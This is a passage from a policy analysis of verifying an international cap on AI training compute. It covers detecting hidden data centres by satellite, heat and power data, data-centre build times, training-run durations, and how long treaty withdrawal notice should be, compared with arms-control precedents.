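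Koopmanschap and Barten do not fully trust any of these limits if the owner hides the site. They say nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to conceal.

It would be better to state the limit in megawatts than in chips, because it depends on heat. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a data centre stage with 20,000 H100-equivalents and only 16 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 10 MW supports 12,500 H100-equivalents, while at Horinger's ratio it supports fewer than 5,000. More compute will fit below the same limit as chips become more efficient, though a state that has only Huawei's current chips can hide less.

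### Looking for heat

Infrared satellites measure heat directly. Scher and Thiergart expect them to help show which data centres are in use, because running and cooling the chips day and night may keep the building within a narrow temperature range. The satellite company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its images show activity at a resolution of 3.5 metres and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. Landsat-8, an older public satellite, has a resolution of 100 metres. But a steelworks also gives off heat at night, and a data centre's owner can spread the heat out or release it somewhere less visible.

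The extreme case is a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at a depth of about 35 metres, releasing up to 200 MW of heat into the sea. By its calculation, even if all the heat stayed in a stream 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so an infrared satellite would probably not detect the heat.

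Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but only from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from its coast, so listening from that close would generally require permission or a covert operation. Wind farms, pumping stations and ships produce a similar hum.

An underwater data center would be much harder to hide during construction than in operation. The capsules need a shipyard that can make large pressure vessels. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cable, and fewer can lay heavy power cables. Most of these ships broadcast their positions. Repairs would also bring vessels back to the site. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians have to fix many such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking factory would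 be a much easier hiding place, since trucks and workers there attract no attention. A finished site on land may be easier to detect than one underwater, but its construction is easier to disguise. If construction ended before anyone started looking, the signatories would have missed their best opportunity to find the site.

### What electricity data can show, with permission

If a country shares its data, electricity records can reveal clusters hundreds of times smaller than satellites can. Parshall studied how the United States could find 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. With cooling, they draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, which is too much for a normal household connection. Such a steady draw would also look strange for most businesses, which use much less power at night. Their average use is typically about half of their peak,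 while a training cluster runs close to its peak all the time. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly average above 90 percent of the peak.

Utilities already do something similar. In British Columbia, hidden cannabis farms were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the 16-chip cluster. The utility looked for gaps between the power entering each part of its network and the total on customers' meters, and it cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

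An evader could put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes the business would need at least five times the cluster's power to mask it, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough for a 16-chip cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 130 such clusters. Inspectors who visited sites at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster after about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. American workplace safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one. Both inspection estimates hold only if inspectors recognise every hidden cluster they visit.

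An inspector with a meter at the data centre itself could even learn what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a site's power use. According to Parshall, they found that this rhythm distinguishes training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model.

None of this data is available for a non-signatory unless it cooperates or someone steals the data. Parshall limits the conclusions to domestic monitoring, where inspectors can trust the measurements, and excludes power that a site generates for itself. A government that controls the utility could falsify the records or build its own power plant. In practice, signatories would have to rely on satellite images of power stations, lines and substations. This is the largest loss when a member leaves the treaty,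 because the smallest cluster that monitors could hope to find in its territory might grow from 16 H100-equivalents to around 10,000.

### Too many candidates

Even a site large enough to detect may be hard to distinguish from other data centres. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, a range that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Suppose one of them is preparing a forbidden training run, and analysts have a test that always recognises it but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test would produce 17 to 66 false alarms along with the one real case. A second test with the same error rate would leave one to three false alarms, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records for this reason. Without power records, analysts would need other evidence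 for the second test, such as an informant's report or a suspicious shipment of chips.

The true number of candidates is probably higher. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the estimate leaves out many Chinese facilities and data centres that companies run for themselves. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, though that category may not correspond to 10 MW. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Facilities in other industries can also be confused with AI data centres. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW.

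The number of facilities grows quickly as the power threshold drops below 10 MW. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 100 kW, the power of about 100 H100s. That estimate excludes hospitals and cold stores that look similar.

False alarms are a bigger problem with non-signatories than with members. A member has to declare its clusters, so inspectors can compare what they find with its list, and any undeclared AI data centre is a violation. A non-signatory provides no list and is free to build data centres, so members have to judge the purpose of each one. For China this would take a permanent intelligence programme, but it is manageable for a small country with three or four large sites, because analysts can study each of them for months.

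### Why there is no seismograph for computing

Arms control has one monitoring system that works well on states outside its treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its organisation runs a worldwide network of 337 facilities that detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network's instruments outside the country detected all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

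A 10 MW data centre releases about as much energy in 100 days as a 20-kiloton nuclear explosion, but it does so gradually and only warms the air a little. The explosion releases its energy almost instantly, and the shock travels through rock for thousands of kilometres, with a pattern that differs from an earthquake's. A data centre's pumps and fans cause vibrations, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that sensors must be near the building to detect them, so the sensors can confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country. The distinctive data traffic of a training run passes between chips on the building's internal network, which an operator can disconnect from the outside world.

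A data centre gives off the same heat whether its chips are training a model above the cap or answering customers' questions. Its heat alone therefore can't reveal a forbidden training run the way the signal from a nuclear test reveals the test.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that borrows from the nuclear test-ban network. It would collect power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use and measurements that operators share voluntarily. Chip exporters and cloud companies in signatory states could supply some of this data. The grid data and operators' measurements would have to come from the observed country, so unlike the test-ban treaty's seismic network, this one would have gaps in its coverage of a state outside the treaty.

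### The legal standing of national technical means

Some arms control treaties protect national technical means by forbidding members to interfere with them or deliberately hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues searched a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties such as SALT I and START. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be new.

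That conclusion looks too strong, because the drafters of an AI treaty would have multilateral models to copy. Article XV of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, forbids both concealment and interference with national technical means. Article IV of the test-ban treaty also forbids such interference.

Neither kind of clause would bind a non-signatory. Signatories could still legally photograph it from orbit, because a state's control over its airspace doesn't extend that far. But the non-signatory would have made no promise against concealment, so it could put a roof over its cooling towers or move its substations indoors. Teague and colleagues point out, however, that unusual efforts to block observation attract suspicion themselves.

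## How much warning would signatories get before a training run?

A state that hides its cooling towers under a roof still has to buy chips, find electricity and put up a building, which takes months or years. The signatories' warning time runs from the day they learn of this build-up to the end of the training run it makes possible. That time depends on how fast the state can build and how early the signatories notice.

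### From the decision to the finished model

Most of the lead times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which estimates how long AI companies wait for each thing they need.

| Stage | Usual length | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and buying land | Often years for commercial projects | Permits and announcements, if the government publishes them |
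| Buying chips | About six months for tens of thousands, almost none if rented | Orders and export records |
| Power supply | 2–3 years for a large new power station, less with generators on site | Turbine orders, power lines, a substation |
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years | Cleared land, then frames, roofs and cooling units |
| Installing the chips | 3–5 months once the building is complete | Finished cooling and power equipment, then turning fans and water vapour |
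| Training | Hours to years | Nothing visible that distinguishes it from ordinary use |

The stages overlap because a developer can order chips and generators during construction, so the total time is usually closer to the length of the longest stage than to the sum of all the stages. By Epoch's estimate, a state that also had to build its own advanced chip factory would need another four to five years, which would give signatories far more warning.

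Planning can take a long time, but little of it is visible in satellite images. Commercial datacenter projects can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A government that already owns the land and issues the permits could skip much of this process.

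Orders for power equipment can give earlier notice. Turbines ordered in 2025 will arrive between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, so a manufacturer's order book could reveal a data center years before it opens. But a government could avoid ordering turbines by diverting electricity from existing factories.

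The first clear sign of a new data centre in satellite images is usually bare ground. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show it, and Epoch AI gets a low-resolution image of a site about every three days, though clouds can hide the ground. But bare ground could also become a warehouse, and analysts may not recognise a data centre until the cooling units arrive, when much of the build time has passed.

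### The fastest sites

The fastest frontier data centre on record took about four months to build. Elon Musk's AI company began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, on 24 April 2024, and the first outward sign was a new road, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site was running the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after work started.

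Other developers have found this hard to copy. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a data centre in New Jersey whose developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer to install, so the job took ten or eleven months. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) consider Colossus 1 unrepresentative because it used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. A government can waive its own permits, though. For a treaty, four months is a reasonable estimate of the shortest build time for a state that already has the chips, the power and an empty factory.

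Sites that use a gigawatt (GW) or more take longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest American projects needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. The one-year figure was a plan for a second Memphis site, which the builders missed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing there to 28 February 2025 and estimates that the site had 490 MW of IT power in early April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. Including power for cooling and other equipment, the site's total probably passed 1 GW between those dates, 13 to 16 months after clearing began.

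But a state could start training before the whole gigawatt was running. Colossus 2 started its first cluster, of 278,000 H100-equivalents, in October 2025, less than eight months after the clearing began.

Sources disagree about whether bigger sites take longer to build. Epoch's lead-time estimates imply that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which monitors building sites by satellite, examined 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that very large campuses went up as fast as smaller ones. It also found that the median build time was five months shorter than older planning models assume. Meta had the fastest project, where it put chips into weatherproof tents before the permanent buildings were ready, but on average its eleven projects took longer than the industry's.

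The sources disagree partly because they start counting at different points. Epoch includes the wait for chips and electricity, while SynMax counts from land clearing and includes only projects that got that far. A project stuck in a queue for power therefore does not lengthen SynMax's average. SynMax's figures are closer to what signatories need if their first sign is cleared land. Those figures suggest that a larger site would not give much more warning than a smaller one, but 94 percent of the sample were large campuses, so SynMax had few smaller sites to compare them with.

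### Do American build times apply elsewhere?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where data centres are built unusually fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a typical 100 MW AI data centre takes to start operating in ten countries, excluding early planning and land permits. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. The estimates were 34 months for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The researchers expect such a site to take another year to reach full capacity.

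Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in the American figure and less in the others, some of which rest on a handful of projects. The American sites in Epoch's data took 13 months on average if they generated their own power and 25 if they used the grid. To be cautious, Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues for grid connections are growing, and then averaged them. That suits an investor, who loses money when a project is late, but signatories have more to fear from a project that finishes early, so the unadjusted 13 months is the safer number for them.

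Much of the gap between countries comes from grid queues and permits. A government that treated a training run as a national emergency could have its own project approved and connected first. The figures for Germany and South Korea therefore probably overstate how much warning a determined state would give.

China is not among the ten countries, but satellite images give some idea of how fast it builds. The table compares the two Memphis sites with two campuses in Inner Mongolia, Huawei's at Horinger and the one described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Months are counted from the first visible work.

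| Site | Work began | First chips running | 100,000 H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Bayin Ulanqab | March 2024 | 15 months | 20 months |
| Horinger | October 2023 | 20 months | 38 months (forecast) |

The Chinese projects in this small sample were clearly slower, but possibly for reasons other than their builders. Both Memphis projects started with an existing building, while the Chinese ones started on open land. Huawei's chips also do less computing per watt, so a Chinese site using them needs more power and cooling for the same compute. The site may also have to wait for chips. A Chinese project with a stock of Nvidia chips and an empty factory might be much faster.

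The Chinese dates are also less certain than they look. For Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI observes when a building is complete, then assumes the chips take three months to install. For American sites it assumes 150 days from when the roof is finished, or longer if the cooling and power equipment is still missing. An analyst who used the wrong assumption for a non-signatory would misjudge the start of operation by about two months.

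### How long the run takes

Once the chips are running, a simple formula gives the length of a training run:

t = C / (N × r)

Here t is the time in seconds, C is the total FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents and r is the useful FLOP each performs per second. A reasonable value for r is 10^15, about half of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. In the older 16-bit format, the chip is half as fast, so every run takes twice as long.

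| Training run | H100-equivalents | Time in 8-bit | Time in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 0.1 days | 0.2 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10,000 | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 116 days | 231 days |

These times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed without long interruptions. Epoch uses 30 percent of the 16-bit peak in one of its examples, and at that rate the last run in the table would take a little over a year.

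The total warning is the build time plus the length of the training run. Suppose the first cluster at Colossus 2 had belonged to a non-signatory that wanted to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. Training would have taken about six weeks on its 278,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic. If signatories had recognised what the land clearing in February 2025 was for, they would have had about nine months before the model was finished. If they had recognised the site only from Epoch's image of 8 September, which shows 121 cooling units, they would have had about twelve weeks. Earlier images might have shown some of those units, but recognising the site late would still have shortened the warning by months.

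With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster would exceed the limit in about an hour. The run itself would give almost no warning, so signatories would have to respond to growth in the state's computing capacity before any forbidden training began.

Even that growth might be too small to see. To complete 10^24 FLOP within a year, a state needs 32 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, or 63 in 16-bit. For 10^27 FLOP it needs a thousand times as many. Satellites can reliably find clusters of about 10,000 or more, so a state with few chips would have to build something visible to do the larger run. A state aiming at the lower cap could put its chips in an office or rent them. Epoch notes that cloud companies rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, often at a few days' notice. A thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days in 8-bit arithmetic, so a state that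 rented them could go from the decision to a finished model in under three weeks.

### New capacity and existing capacity

Build times provide warning only if a state still needs to build. A state that already owns enough chips can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a new model, with no land clearing, new cooling units or chip orders to alert signatories.

AI companies routinely change what they use a data centre for. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a typical site will train models while its chips are new and later serve users. A state could do the reverse and switch a site from serving users to training models.

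The data centre Colossus 1 changed users with little visible sign. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of the site's compute from its owner, SpaceXAI. Epoch bought an image of the site on 15 June and saw no major change since February apart from some solar panels nearby. It knew about the new user only because the companies had announced the deal, and it had to assume that the handover took place around the start of June. The type of work may not have changed, since both companies may have used the chips for training. But if 276,000 H100-equivalents can change users without any sign outside, a government could probably change their task just as quietly.

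An infrared image might show that a site had become slightly hotter. According to Epoch AI, data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, and a long training run would probably keep them closer to the top of that range. But a month of heavy customer use would have the same effect.

Computing capacity outside the United States and China is growing. Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, started operating on 1 December 2026 with 253,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A state that controlled a site of that size could complete 10^27 FLOP in about 46 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or three months in 16-bit. Signatories would have known about the site well before it opened, but they might get no warning of a change in its purpose.

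How much warning signatories get depends on whether a state already has enough compute to exceed the cap in a reasonable time. If it doesn't, their warning includes the time the state needs to acquire more. If it does, they get at most the length of the run, and only if an insider tells them when the run starts.

### Can analysts forecast when a site will open?

If a state still has to build its data centres, the signatories would need to predict when those centres will open. American projects can be used to test such predictions, because their developers announce dates that analysts can compare with satellite images.

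In spring 2026, SynMax's images suggested that about 40 percent of the American AI data centres due that year would be more than three months late, according to a *Financial Times* analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. One example was a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle will equip for OpenAI. In early April, workers had cleared six plots, but only one showed signs of construction. Tom's Hardware says the entire 1.4 GW campus was due in late 2026, but according to Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*, the developer had promised only the first building by then. SynMax thought that building could open in December 2026 at the earliest, or at the end of 2027 if built at a typical pace. OpenAI and Oracle said the work was on schedule.

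Knuhtsen and colleagues think that talk of widespread delays is exaggerated. They were responding to a different estimate, that half of all 2026 capacity would be late or cancelled, but their argument also applies here. They say that most projects that slip were never realistic, because the developers had announced them without financing, equipment or a grid connection. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other firms build and lease out. This is weak evidence, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. But SynMax's data also suggest that announcements are a poor guide. Developers once claimed that nearly 600 projects would open in 2026, and by April SynMax expected about 200.

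The best test of data center forecasts so far is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, although SynMax was evaluating its own product. It examined 168 projects, totaling 11 GW of capacity, that were listed in September 2025 and that developers expected to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time. Twelve of the projects had announced dates earlier than SynMax thought physically possible, and eleven of those were late.

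The twelfth, a 30 MW site, opened on time anyway. This error is minor for SynMax's customers but dangerous for signatories, who need to know the earliest date a site could open. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to compute, 30 MW would support more than 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed MIRI's cap in less than a day.

Another 5.3 GW opened by June at projects that had not been on the September list. About half of the new capacity was therefore missing from the forecast nine months earlier, in a country where developers usually publicise their plans. SynMax says it eventually monitored most of these sites, but it does not say how many were already under construction in September. The list may have missed some that were, while others may have been started later and built quickly. In either case, signatories who expected a year's notice could get less.

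Epoch has also been too optimistic about opening dates. In November 2025 it forecast that five American sites would pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. At least two had not by the start of December. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, had 676 MW of IT power, and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, due in March, had 636 MW. Adding the higher of Epoch's two standard allowances for cooling and other equipment leaves both below 950 MW of total power. Epoch had described the Microsoft site as a borderline case.

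Most of these errors favour signatories, since a late project gives them more time. But if a non-signatory announced a giant data centre for next year, a worried member might believe it and leave the treaty over a site that would not open for another three years. Satellite images of the construction would help to prevent this. They would help less with a secret project, because analysts would have no announcement to guide their search.

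Analysts can also be wrong about what a site contains today. In November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because it revised its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. The revision raised the estimated time for a 10^27 FLOP training run at Wuhu, in 8-bit arithmetic, from about four months to about seven. Three weeks later, Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third.

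## How long should notice of withdrawal be if signatories cannot see outsiders' capacity grow?

If a signatory fears an outsider, it may have only rough, changing estimates of the outsider's compute when it decides whether to leave the treaty. To leave, it must give notice, and it may not train above the cap until the notice period ends.

Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains that every party's obligations continue during the notice period, including those of the departing state, which also stays responsible for any breach it commits before its exit takes effect. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would keep their access to that state's data centres until the last day of that period.

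### The case for short notice and the case for long notice

States include withdrawal clauses because they can't foresee how a treaty will turn out. Helfer compares such a clause to an insurance policy that makes governments more willing to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) lists two risks it covers, that other members may leave and that outside conditions may change. For a training cap, the most worrying outside change is a non-signatory building enough compute to overtake the members. A member that has to wait a year before it can respond is poorly protected against this risk, which is a reason to keep the notice period short.

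The remaining signatories, by contrast, benefit from long notice. If a member could leave overnight, it could prepare a forbidden training run while the others kept to the cap, then withdraw and start the run the next morning. Long notice makes this less attractive and gives the others time to react. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, argues that states design notice periods to prevent this kind of opportunism. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports that Koremenos also found longer notice in treaties with enforcement problems, where members are tempted to break the rules. A training cap would have a severe enforcement problem, so her finding suggests that notice should be long.

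A slow exit can also give voters time to replace the government that wants it. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Members could not give notice in the agreement's first three years and then had to give a year's notice, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. His successor rejoined the agreement after the country had been outside it for 107 days.

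A longer notice period gives the remaining signatories more time to negotiate and prepare, but it does not shorten the head start of the member that withdraws first. If one member gives notice and another takes two months to decide to follow, the first will be free two months earlier, whether the treaty requires three months' notice or two years'. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, avoided this problem because one member's notice ended the treaty for all of them on the same date.

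Helfer describes the drafters' task as balancing two risks. If leaving is too easy, members will do it whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, but if it is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or may stay in and break the rules. Poor information about outsiders makes this balance harder to strike, because a member can claim to be responding to a secret build-up and the others cannot check the claim.

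### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty. He argues that the signatories should at least have enough time to stay ahead of a lagging non-signatory that has the chips for a training run at the cap and is beginning to build the facilities.

He then assumes that the cap is about what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so the outsider has to build one such data centre. The fastest plan he found for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier site took around four months. He uses the shorter time, so a signatory that gave notice on the day the outsider broke ground would be free of the cap when the outsider's data centre was ready.

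Finke attaches two conditions: build times must not fall, and signatories must have no reliable way to prevent or predict growth in an outsider's compute. He adds that the latter "might well be the case if large-scale compute monitoring is implemented". He presumably means that monitoring might give signatories a reliable way to do so, though his wording literally says that they might lack one. If monitoring did give them one, they would no longer have to plan for the fastest possible surprise buildup.

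Finke assumes that signatories cannot predict the outsider's growth. But four months' notice is short enough only if they learn of the construction on its first day, and a state that cannot see outsiders' capacity grow will probably learn of it later.

The right notice period also depends on the size of the cap Finke assumes. He models his treaty on the MIRI draft, but an outsider with rented chips could exceed that draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP within weeks, so no practical notice period would be short enough. Since some existing models exceed that cap, signatories would probably worry about a much larger run, and the relevant build time would be how long an outsider needs to prepare for that run.

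### Allowing for late discovery and a slow restart

The following inequality is not Finke's. It extends his argument to signatories that discover the construction late or need time to resume training:

N ≤ B − D − R

The longest notice period that still lets a signatory resume large-scale training by the time an outsider's data centre opens is N = B − D − R. Here N is the notice period, B is the outsider's build time, D is the delay between the start of construction and the signatories learning of it, and R is the time a signatory needs to restart training after the notice expires. The formula sets no minimum, so it does not account for the remaining signatories' interest in a longer period.

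The delays and restart times in the table are illustrations, except in Finke's case, where both are zero.

| Case | B | D | R | Longest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's case | 4 months | 0 | 0 | 4 months |
| Signatories learn two months late | 4 months | 2 months | 0 | 2 months |
| They also need a month to restart | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| They learn when the site opens | 4 months | 4 months | 0 | None |
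| The outsider takes 20 months to build | 20 months | 6 months | 2 months | 12 months |

The 20 months in the last row is how long the Chinese campus at Bayin Ulanqab took to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft would be short enough against an outsider that slow. But the drafters have to set one notice period before they know which outsider will matter, so they can't assume it will be that slow.

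A secret project would probably take longer than two months to discover. An analyst who recognised Colossus 2 only from the September 2025 image would have had about six weeks before its first cluster started. With a notice period longer than that, even a signatory that could restart instantly would still have been under the cap when the outsider began training.

The restart time is harder to estimate. A signatory whose large clusters are serving customers could switch them to training quickly, but it would need longer if the treaty had also broken up its research teams. R should include only the work that has to wait until the notice period ends, not preparation that the treaty permits during it. Finke mentions proposals for signatories to hold keys that could stop each other's AI hardware from running, though he assumes that no such system exists. If one did, the restart could depend on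 whether the other signatories were willing to release the chips.

Governments also need time to decide. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked the notice in March 2017 after a South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval first. That dispute lasted longer than Finke's notice period. According to Helfer, several countries require their legislatures to approve withdrawal from any treaty. A signatory with such a rule should count the expected debate as part of D.

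Signatories may have more time than the inequality implies, because it requires them to start training by the time the outsider's site opens, when they may only need to finish first. An outsider with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 116 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. A signatory with 278,000 would take about 42 days, so it could start up to 74 days later and still finish no later than the outsider. That would make up for a two-month delay in discovery. A signatory would gain no extra time if its cluster were smaller than the outsider's, and very little if the runs took only hours.

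Four months is therefore best read as an upper limit on the notice period, for a fast outsider that the signatories notice at once. If they expect to learn of a build-up late and have no large advantage in compute, the same reasoning supports a notice period closer to one or two months. That would give the remaining signatories very little time to respond to a withdrawal.

### Notice periods in existing treaties

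| Treaty | Notice period | Must the state give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Yes |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 1 year | No |
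| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 1 year | Yes |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No |

Finke's appendix lists the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires only three, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The error does not affect his derivation, but correcting it makes his four months longer than the notice in the main nuclear treaty rather than shorter. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also had a three-month period, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017).

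Finke also compares his four-month figure with treaties in general. It is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of those agreements require longer notice. According to Helfer, 60 percent of the 142 agreements in their random sample had an exit clause, or about 85, so the 86 are probably the ones with such a clause. Most of the sample was bilateral, and more than half of its security agreements had no exit clause. The percentile is therefore a weak guide to what states accept in arms control, where four months is fairly ordinary.

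Arms control treaties could set notice periods of a few months because the weapons took years to build. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, when its nuclear programme was already well advanced, and first tested a bomb in October 2006. A large battleship took about four years to build, twice the notice period in the Washington treaty. A data centre that takes four months to build leaves a much smaller margin, so copying the usual notice period of three or six months from an older treaty would be risky.

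The Washington treaty also shows what can happen during a long notice period. Japan gave notice at the end of December 1934, and the treaty was to end two years later, Time magazine reported. The treaty required all the parties to meet within a year of such a notice, according to a copy of the text at the National Library of New Zealand. They met in London, but Japan walked out in January 1936, and Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March. The notice period gave them time to agree on a replacement, but it also gave Japan time to design battleships far above the old limit of 35,000 tons. Japan laid down the first of these less than a year after the treaty ended.

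The three powers then faced an outsider, Japan, whose construction they could not see. Their new treaty let them exceed its limits if a non-signatory did so, so they could respond without withdrawing. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, they raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons. Japan's new ships displaced more than 60,000. Japan's refusal had been enough to make the signatories suspicious, but they had no way to learn how far the limit needed to rise.

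### Giving a reason for leaving

Seven of the ten treaties in the table let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The member must describe these events in its notice. Under the NPT, the notice goes to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council.

Helfer points out that the departing state generally decides for itself whether the events are serious enough to justify withdrawal. The clause therefore can't stop a determined government from leaving, but it does make the government state its reasons publicly. An AI treaty could similarly require a member that wanted to leave over an outsider's data centre to name the site. Other members could examine the claim if they had evidence of their own, but otherwise they would have to decide whether to trust the departing state.

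The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for leaving an arms control treaty over what outsiders might build. The treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal, partly because the treaty hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists and what he called rogue states, none of which were parties to it. The exit took effect six months later, in June 2002. The wait did the United States little harm, since North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. A signatory that waited six months while an outsider built another Colossus 1 would still be bound by the cap for almost two months after the site was running at full size.

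North Korea showed how a state can evade a notice period. It gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was ending the suspension and would be out of the treaty the next day. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending a notice and counting the days already served. An AI treaty could state that any new notice must run for the full period.

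In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, accusing the United States of non-compliance, rather than using the treaty's withdrawal clause. New START had no provision for suspension. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with an AI treaty. Compliance with a notice period would also depend on reputation, and a government that believes it is about to lose a race may decide that the months it gains by ignoring the period are worth the damage.

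### Leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause

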